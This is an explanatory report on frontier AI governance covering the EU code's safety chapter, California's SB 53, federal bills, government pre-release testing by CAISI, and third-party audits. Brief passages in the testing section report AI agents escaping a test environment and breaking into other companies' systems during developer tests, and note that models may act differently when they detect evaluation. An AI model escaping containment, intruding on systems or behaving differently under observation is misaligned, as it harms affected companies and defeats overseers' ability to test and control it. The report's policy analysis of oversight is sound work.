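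The exemption for free and open-source models does not cover the copyright policy or the training-data summary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists a later deadline, August 2, 2027, for bringing models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice gives the details. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers, and a chapter on safety and security for those with systemic-risk models.

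### The safety chapter step by step

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a series of commitments. A company that signs it starts by writing a framework, as in California. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a systemic-risk model or at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, whichever is earlier. A developer that gave notice on March 1 would have until March 29, or until March 22 if it planned to release the model on April 5. The company must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

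The framework must include some things that the American laws do not require. The company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It must also disclose whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to develop or release a model.

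Before release, the company carries out a full risk assessment, which begins with **identifying risks**. Staff list possible systemic risks based on what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents, including near misses. They add four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then write scenarios for how each risk could lead to harm.

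The next step is analysis, in which the company gathers evidence on each risk from outside the model, such as research literature, incident databases and forecasts of computing trends. It also tests the model, works out how the model could contribute to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The company continues monitoring after release and uses the results to update its analysis.

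The company then compares its estimates with **acceptance criteria** that it wrote beforehand. These divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Suppose a developer's first cyber tier covers models that help an attacker exploit known software flaws, and its second covers models that find and exploit new flaws without help. The developer has decided to accept a second-tier model only if it can limit who uses the model. If tests show that its new model is in the second tier, the developer cannot release it without restrictions.

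If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer in the example might offer the model only to vetted security firms, then reassess the risk with that limit in place. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists other safeguards the code suggests, including filtering the training data and changing how the model behaves. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, signatories commit to decide, based on this assessment, whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model.

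Finally, the company sends the AI Office a model report before the model goes on the market. According to BCLP, the report covers how the company identified and analyzed the risks, among other things. The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material.

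Signatories continue this work after release, running quicker tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of training compute, and expanding the assessment if the results are worrying. At least every 12 months, they must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They must record any failures to follow it, with reasons, and log what changed in each new version and why.

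As in California, the weakness of this process is that each company chooses how much risk to accept. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the criteria beforehand at least prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release decision. This is only partly true, because a signatory may update its framework and could still loosen a tier some weeks before a release. However, it would have to explain the change in the log and give the new version to a regulator that can question it, which is more than California requires.

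### Who signed the code

Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the European Commission's AI code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on it.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The company said it supports AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025, citing Reuters). The Commission notes that xAI must still comply with the AI Act on transparency and copyright, and must demonstrate its compliance by other means.

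Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that a provider outside the code must demonstrate compliance "through other means".

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The article also reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies do face pressure to sign, but the accusation is overstated, since Meta declined and xAI signed only one chapter. However, Samwald and colleagues state in the code's objectives that following the code is not conclusive evidence of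 compliance with the Act.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would create a national version of the state duties. Large developers would have to publish a framework within a year of the law's passage or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The required topics, the yearly review and the 30-day deadline for justifying a material change closely follow California's.

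Unlike SB 53, the bill would give a federal official power over what the documents contain. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks, and then review them every year. The Under Secretary could also set standards for how companies justify their redactions. These powers would make it harder for a company to publish a framework that covers every topic without committing to anything.

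Minimum requirements for a document are still different from a safety standard for a model. The Under Secretary could, for example, require a company to give a measurable threshold for help with biological weapons without deciding where the threshold should be. For the very large developers, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies, licensed outside verifiers would judge whether the framework was good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of both, and two competent verifiers could easily reach different answers.

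Trahan's rewrite may change these details. Hashim and colleagues report that it would leave stronger state laws in force, so a developer would probably have to meet both New York's requirement for detail and any federal requirement.

### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and much of the information collected under it is confidential. The internal-use summaries that companies send the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law, as are reports of safety incidents. The office's first public report, with anonymized and combined information about incidents, is due on January 1, 2027. Until then, outsiders can rely only on the frameworks and model reports.

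*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), is the main study of SB 53 so far. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain ways to check that evidence. The report presents this as an answer to a dilemma, since early rules may lock in bad policy but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

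California has yet to develop much of its system for checking developers' disclosures. The authors say that the state needs to strengthen how it evaluates models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices the state faces as it begins implementing the law. Leaving this undecided is a significant gap in a disclosure law, because officials can check little in a framework that is too general.

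Ziosi, one of the report's authors, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU code. Since finishing their work on the report, co-author Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives the companies' filings, and co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, one of the companies that must file. The authors disclose these moves. Their experience makes the report useful on how to carry out the law, but they are not detached observers of whether it works.

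Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It rated SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles, including safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the law foundational but limited, and asked whether rules centered on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. The analysis is dated 10 days after the law took effect, and its ratings apply only to the text of the statute. They identify omissions in the law but cannot show whether companies' frameworks are sound or whether publishing them has changed anyone's behavior.

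### Secrets, security and duplicated paperwork

Developers have three main objections to publishing more. A detailed account of how a company tests and protects its models may reveal trade secrets to competitors. It may also help attackers get past safeguards by explaining which ones failed and how. The third objection is that each new law adds another set of documents to prepare.

The usual reply to the first two is that companies can redact, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction was necessary, and the company's stated reason may be vague. The European approach handles this better because the AI Office sees the whole framework and must by law protect confidential information. Its drawback is that independent researchers, who often find errors that an agency misses, may see only a summary. A state could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to publish their thresholds,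 results and release decisions, and to give the sensitive details of tests and safeguards to a regulator. New York already has the power to move in this direction by regulation.

The complaint about paperwork is weaker for frameworks than for other filings, because the states' requirements are so similar and companies can reuse their system cards. Illinois will let a developer meet its whole act by complying with an equivalent federal law that also requires outside audits, while California and New York allow this only for incident reports. A company that also operates in Europe must prepare longer, more technical documents for the AI Office, but most of the underlying tests would be the same.

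### Companies writing their own standards

Critics make the opposite complaint, that these laws leave the most important decision to the companies. A developer under commercial pressure chooses the danger level at which it must act, and the state then holds it to that choice. In May 2026 New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to change this. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would direct the state to adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, strict enough to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Officials would review the standards every year in light of new science and any incidents.

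Defenders of the present laws reply that the companies have much of the expertise and that the field changes too fast for fixed rules. A test written into a statute this year might be useless by the time it took effect. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, which would have outside verifiers judge each framework instead of putting detailed technical standards into law.

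This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but it does not show that companies should choose how much risk the public bears. Measuring whether a model can help build a weapon takes technical skill, but deciding how much help is too much is a judgment about other people's safety, which an elected government is better placed to make. The Gounardes bill would partly separate these two tasks, since regulators would set the minimum, consult developers and update it each year. The bigger problem is its deadline of July 2028, which is a long time away for rules about models that companies replace every few months.

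Disclosure has advanced faster than other proposals largely because neither large developers nor safety advocates oppose it. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September that both groups supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Companies support disclosure because published frameworks mostly state what they already do, while many safety advocates want the frameworks as a basis for stricter rules.

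## Government testing before release

Companies usually run the tests they summarize in their model reports. Government testing lets officials examine a model themselves before the public can use it.

The developer starts by giving evaluators access to the model, often including a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model will normally refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model has the knowledge. A customer who tricked the model, or a thief who stole its weights, might still get the answer. Evaluators therefore use the less restricted version to measure what the model can do, and the finished version to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

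The testers then give the model tasks. To test whether it can carry out cyberattacks, they might connect it to a closed network of computers with known flaws and record how many it breaks into and how much help it needs. They report the results to the developer afterwards. No US federal law requires developers to take part in these tests or to fix the problems found.

### CAISI's agreements

The main American testing body is CAISI, a small center inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. MeriTalk reports that the center has renegotiated the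 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Staff from other agencies can take part through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators could use weapons information that they would not put on a company's ordinary servers.

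The announcement sets no minimum testing time, and the only model changes it mentions are "voluntary product improvements." Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessment reports. For test results, outsiders now depend largely on what each developer chooses to include in its own model report.

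### The order of June 2

President Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a second route for testing. It calls for a classified benchmark to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model that scores above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

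The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and work with officials to choose those partners. They would include operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers exploit them.

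The order's 30-day window runs back from a model's release to trusted partners. Many news reports instead count it from the public release, which comes later. Suppose a company plans to give a model to trusted partners on October 1 and to the public on November 1. Under the order's wording, the government could have it from September 1, a month before any partner. If the window ran back from public release, government access might not start until October 2, the day after the partners got the model.

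The benchmark also covers fewer risks than lawmakers usually cite. A model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below a cyber threshold, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, which cover national security risks in general. The gap is serious because scientists have already tried to use AI for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic reported on September 10 that it had shut down several such efforts involving its model Claude, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

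The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) explains that a mandatory system would probably need an act of Congress, except for conditions the government places on its own purchases.

### Reports about the August framework

A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through it on August 4 with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had not published it by September 10. Public knowledge of its contents comes from people who described it to reporters, mostly anonymously, and their accounts do not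 always agree with each other or with the order.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on the meeting and described a framework for closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, with neither clearly defined. Models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Several parts of the administration would take part. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible.

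Attendees could not scan or photograph the document. A month later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the framework's lack of public incident reporting. One source in the article described the definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies that they know when they are making one.

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. The exemption covers Chinese models as well as American ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. However, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials also told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

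| | Text of the June order | Press reports on the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed, state-of-the-art, with national security risks |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 30 days before release, using a nearly finished version |
| Reviewers | NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials | Officials from several agencies |
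| Protection of the model | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements | High-security storage and access logs |
| Open-weight models | No exemption | Excluded, with an extension under consideration |
| Results | Government shares cyber assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | No duty to publish results or disclose participation |

Leaving out open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer cannot recall open weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The administration's reasons are mainly economic. Lau and colleagues reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged it to preserve access to open models. A voluntary program might not have attracted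 Chinese developers anyway. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for compulsory testing of both open and closed models.

The government was reviewing models before the framework was ready. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive." The reviewers have not given a comparable public account.

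### Three bills with different tests

The draft SAFE AI Act would replace this arrangement with compulsory testing by government staff. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that failed. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on private verifiers for testing.

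An evaluator inside the company could follow a model during training, read the company's test results and question the engineers who ran the tests. Under the August framework, officials would reportedly see a nearly finished model for a few weeks. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei's November outline also calls for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access," but describes them as independent rather than as government staff. Either kind of evaluator could grow too close to company staff, and rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk.

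Requiring tests before internal use would also cover models that a company uses only internally. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agent escaped during a test. Such a law would have to cover the safety of the tests as well as their results. The other difficulty is that the draft delays most of its measures by 18 months. If Congress passed it on March 1, 2027, the testing program would probably begin around September 2028.

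Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced on July 21, would also set up a framework for testing models before deployment.

The oldest of the three proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced in September 2025. It would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, require developers of models above 10^26 operations to participate, and bar them from putting a model on the market without going through the program. Biometric Update reports that developers would have to hand over code and model weights and would face daily fines for not complying.

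If officials had a model's weights, they could test it on government computers without the developer watching. But this would create another copy that spies could steal, and the weights are among the most valuable things these companies own. The Department of Energy could plausibly run such a program because it already has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

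Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother American innovation with burdensome rules and signaled that the House would not act before the elections.

### Voluntary or compulsory

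Voluntary testing has already given the government access to models from the leading American companies. Companies that cooperate by choice may also share more information than those that fear a penalty. But a developer can opt out when it has the most to hide. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

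Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, compares AI with medicine, where companies must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. She argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She also points out that AI companies employ most of the researchers who could do the testing, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A legal duty alone would not give officials the people who know how to run the tests.

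Cairncross opposes compulsion because he thinks any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of being completed. But a duty to hand over a model for testing, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would not go out of date when the tests changed.

Companies also have reasons to distrust a voluntary system. In June, the government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models, which it could do without a testing law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was devising a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Earlier in the year,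 the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued to overturn the label.

These objections come from opponents of regulation, but they partly support a testing law. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would give a developer more protection than a voluntary program that officials can back up with unrelated powers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed something in between, an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. His proposal would give companies a significant say over safety reviews, so critics of industry influence would probably object.

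### Can CAISI do the work?

CAISI had about $15 million this year, according to Transformer, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. That is about 6 percent of the $250 million in chip rent for the larger model in the earlier example. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

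The June House draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. If CAISI spent all its money on the roughly five frontier labs, that would be $20 million per lab each year, compared with $3 million now. But Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, reached a House Science Committee vote in June with only $20 million for CAISI, because House rules barred the committee from exceeding the appropriators' ceiling. Bullock told Transformer that at this level CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better."

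The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement works only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are so few labs to cover. That seems right as long as the number of labs stays small and Congress funds the testing. If officials had to approve models but lacked the staff to test them, they would either delay releases or approve models after superficial checks.

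CAISI's standing within the government is another problem. It reportedly tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision to impose them. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily. The center still has respected technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

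The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a basis in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to abolish. The June draft would also have moved it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed taking it out of the Commerce Department, because a department charged with promoting economic growth may be reluctant to delay a profitable product, however well CAISI is funded.

### Secret rules

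Officials have a good reason to keep the cyber benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. Publishing the rules on how companies apply, how long a review takes and who sees the model would create neither risk. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official replied that the administration would not necessarily broadcast unclassified material to everyone.

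Smaller developers have the strongest complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Semafor reported that companies outside the August meeting may stay out of the program because they know too little about it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Newcomers cannot plan for a review while a model is still in training, as large companies that have seen the rules can.

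Secrecy also prevents the public from judging the reviews. If a released model caused serious damage, nobody outside the program could tell whether the evaluators had missed the danger, found it and been ignored, or never received the model. The government could publish the dates of each review, the risks it covered and a short conclusion without revealing the test questions.

### The cost of waiting

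The length of the window was one of the main disputes over the order. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

The difference between a 30-day and a 90-day review window is large for companies that release models often. A company that releases a new covered model every three months would have one under review for about a third of the year with the shorter window and nearly all of it with the longer one. Review adds less delay if it runs alongside the company's own final tests. The reported preference for nearly finished models makes this harder, because officials would start when the company was almost ready to release the model.

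Delaying a release can also harm security, because defenders have to wait for a model that could help them find flaws. The order's early access for trusted partners is meant to reduce this harm. However, 30 days is shorter than some delays companies choose themselves. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

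### What a few weeks can reveal

Short tests can find real problems. The model reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. They listed none from CAISI, according to Transformer, though CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish.

A few weeks should be enough to measure many hacking skills, because evaluators can set hundreds of tasks and check automatically whether the model succeeded. Rare failures are much harder to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. Evaluators who ran 10,000 conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public held 100 million conversations a day with the model, it would happen about 100 times a day.

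Loss of control is also difficult to test for, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that as models become more powerful "it's harder to conduct oversight of them." Evaluators can look for this change in behavior by making tests resemble ordinary work and by examining a model's internal activity, but these methods take time and depend on the developer's cooperation.

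Some harm also occurs before the testing window opens. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other companies' systems this summer did so during the developers' own tests, so a review shortly before release would have come too late. Evaluators need access earlier in development to address that danger, and they need to keep testing after release to find rare failures that appear only with heavy use. CAISI's agreements allow testing at both stages, but a developer can still refuse, and $15 million a year does not pay for much of it.

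## Independent audits

Illinois, two of the main bills in Congress, and the White House Accord rely on private auditors instead of government testers such as CAISI. The auditors' jobs would differ, since an auditor can check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, whether that framework is adequate, or whether a particular model is safe.

Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone build biological weapons, and to restrict any model that scores above 80 percent. A compliance auditor checks the records to confirm that staff ran the test and restricted the models that scored above the limit. An auditor judging whether the framework is adequate asks whether a model that scores 75 percent is already dangerous, and whether the test measures the right skills. An evaluator of model safety tests the model directly. If the company's test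 is poor, the company could pass the compliance audit every year and still release a dangerous model.

King compares a compliance review to a professor glancing at an essay to check that it is complete and on topic. Judging adequacy is more like working out whether the essay's argument is sound, which takes far longer.

| Measure | What the outsider checks | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own framework | Auditor hired by the developer |
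| FRONTIER Act (July text), large developers | Compliance with the framework | Auditor hired by the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (July text), very large developers | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards, as well as compliance | Licensed verification organization for adequacy |
| White House Accord | Whether the company's controls work as intended | Auditor or evaluator chosen by the company |
| MONITOR Act | Models that need approval before release | Verification organizations |
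| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety of each model | Government evaluators |

The accord is near the compliance end of this scale, because its auditors check a company's controls against the company's own intentions. In California and New York, large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but neither state requires an audit.

### Illinois's yearly audits

The Illinois audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Each year the company must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the act and, as Levi and colleagues explain, to assess its internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit tests whether the developer has "substantially complied". That wording should let an auditor overlook a form filed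 a day late, but it also lets the auditor decide how serious a lapse must be to fail the test.

Law firms describe the scope of Illinois's audits differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to audits "examining model risks and mitigations," which suggests that auditors would examine the models themselves. A narrower description fits the compliance test better, so an Illinois auditor will probably read a developer's test results without repeating the tests.

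The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, apart from the fee. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which covers the bill before the governor signed it, adds that the fee cannot depend on the results and that the auditor must have access to reasonably necessary material. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it.

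Illinois's framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day, so the first auditors will have little history under Illinois law to examine. They can also examine older records, because California has required the same companies to follow published frameworks since January 2026. The public may not see an audit summary until late 2028 or later.

The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously despite opposition from technology trade groups, including one backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* took their endorsements as a sign that the two companies did not expect the audits to be onerous. It also reported that some people were already discussing tougher state laws, with accredited auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside evaluations of models.

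### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The June draft of the federal bill would have required every large developer to hire a licensed organization to check compliance and adequacy. CAISI would have certified those organizations, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July the sponsors moved licensing to the new Under Secretary for AI Security and limited the adequacy check to very large developers, of which there are roughly five. Other large developers need only a yearly compliance audit, and their auditors don't need a license.

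The compliance audit in the U.S. House of Representatives text resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor must describe any material departure from the framework, explain the reasons for it, and assess whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

For the adequacy check, an organization first applies for a license. It submits a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would keep them current, and how it would get problems fixed. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the whole AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer meets that standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

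The standard compares a model's benefits with its expected loss, p × L, where p is the yearly chance of a disaster and L is the loss it would cause. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $5 billion a year and considers a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes, but if it is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. Verifiers have no past disasters of this kind from which to estimate p, so an honest verifier could defend passing or failing the model.

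Once hired, the organization reports at least every six months, sending its findings to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about them. The organization then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the opinion, the developer must pass it to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If officials think the developer has redacted too much, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions.

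Between reports, the organization must file a supplement within seven days of concluding that new information undermines an earlier favorable finding. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The government can revoke an organization's license on grounds that include a misleading plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, and verified models that turn out not to meet the standard. In the last case, the organization can defend itself by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find.

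If the new Congress passed the July text on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August, and compliance audits would begin by March 2028. If the Under Secretary licensed the first available organization on January 1, 2028, existing very large developers would have until January 1, 2029 to hire a licensed organization. The first adequacy report might not arrive until the summer of 2029.

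King would extend the adequacy check to companies that meet either the revenue or the spending test, which would include a research lab with high spending and no revenue.

Trahan's November revision keeps the verification organizations, according to Hashim and colleagues. The July bill remains the only full text of the licensing rules. The revision's clearest effect on audits is on what states may require. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the July bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on outside audits, while the revision would let more protective state laws stand. Under the revision, a state could demand an adequacy check from a company that needed only a compliance audit under federal law.

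MONITOR would also rely on verification organizations instead of direct government testing, but it would give their findings more weight. FRONTIER lets a developer release a model even if its verifier still objects, unless the government issues an emergency order. MONITOR would require official approval before release, so a private verifier's mistake could contribute directly to a decision to approve a dangerous model or block a safe one.

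### The White House Accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on September 29 without waiting for Congress. According to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, President Trump signed it with six executives: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

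The accord has four layers. The bottom layer is technical controls, which monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and should stop it from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses the controls. At the top, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

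The September text had no dates. The White House published a set of dates on December 3, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The dates apply to the same companies, except that SpaceX, xAI's parent, replaces xAI.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
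| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold an independent board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord's main advantage is that its auditors should be under contract a year before the Illinois duty begins. However, it sets no date by which they must finish an audit, the board review is only a target, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

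The dates are also in an odd order, because companies will hire auditors up to a month before they have the minimum standards that the auditors are supposed to check. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works and perhaps influence the standards. But an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether it works.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish the audit or send it to the government. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". A law could fairly easily add the missing completion date, public summary and penalty.

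### Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and the accord, the developer chooses its auditor. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act forbid fees that depend on the result, so a developer cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. But an auditor may still be lenient because it wants to be hired again next year.

This problem would be worse than usual in such a small market. A verifier with two of the five very large developers as clients might lose half its income if one of them left. The July bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding, and sending reports to officials and the developer at the same time makes it harder for the developer to get bad findings softened. But the bill does not stop a developer from changing verifiers after a harsh report. The Under Secretary could address this in the conflict-of-interest rules, for example by requiring developers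 to explain any change.

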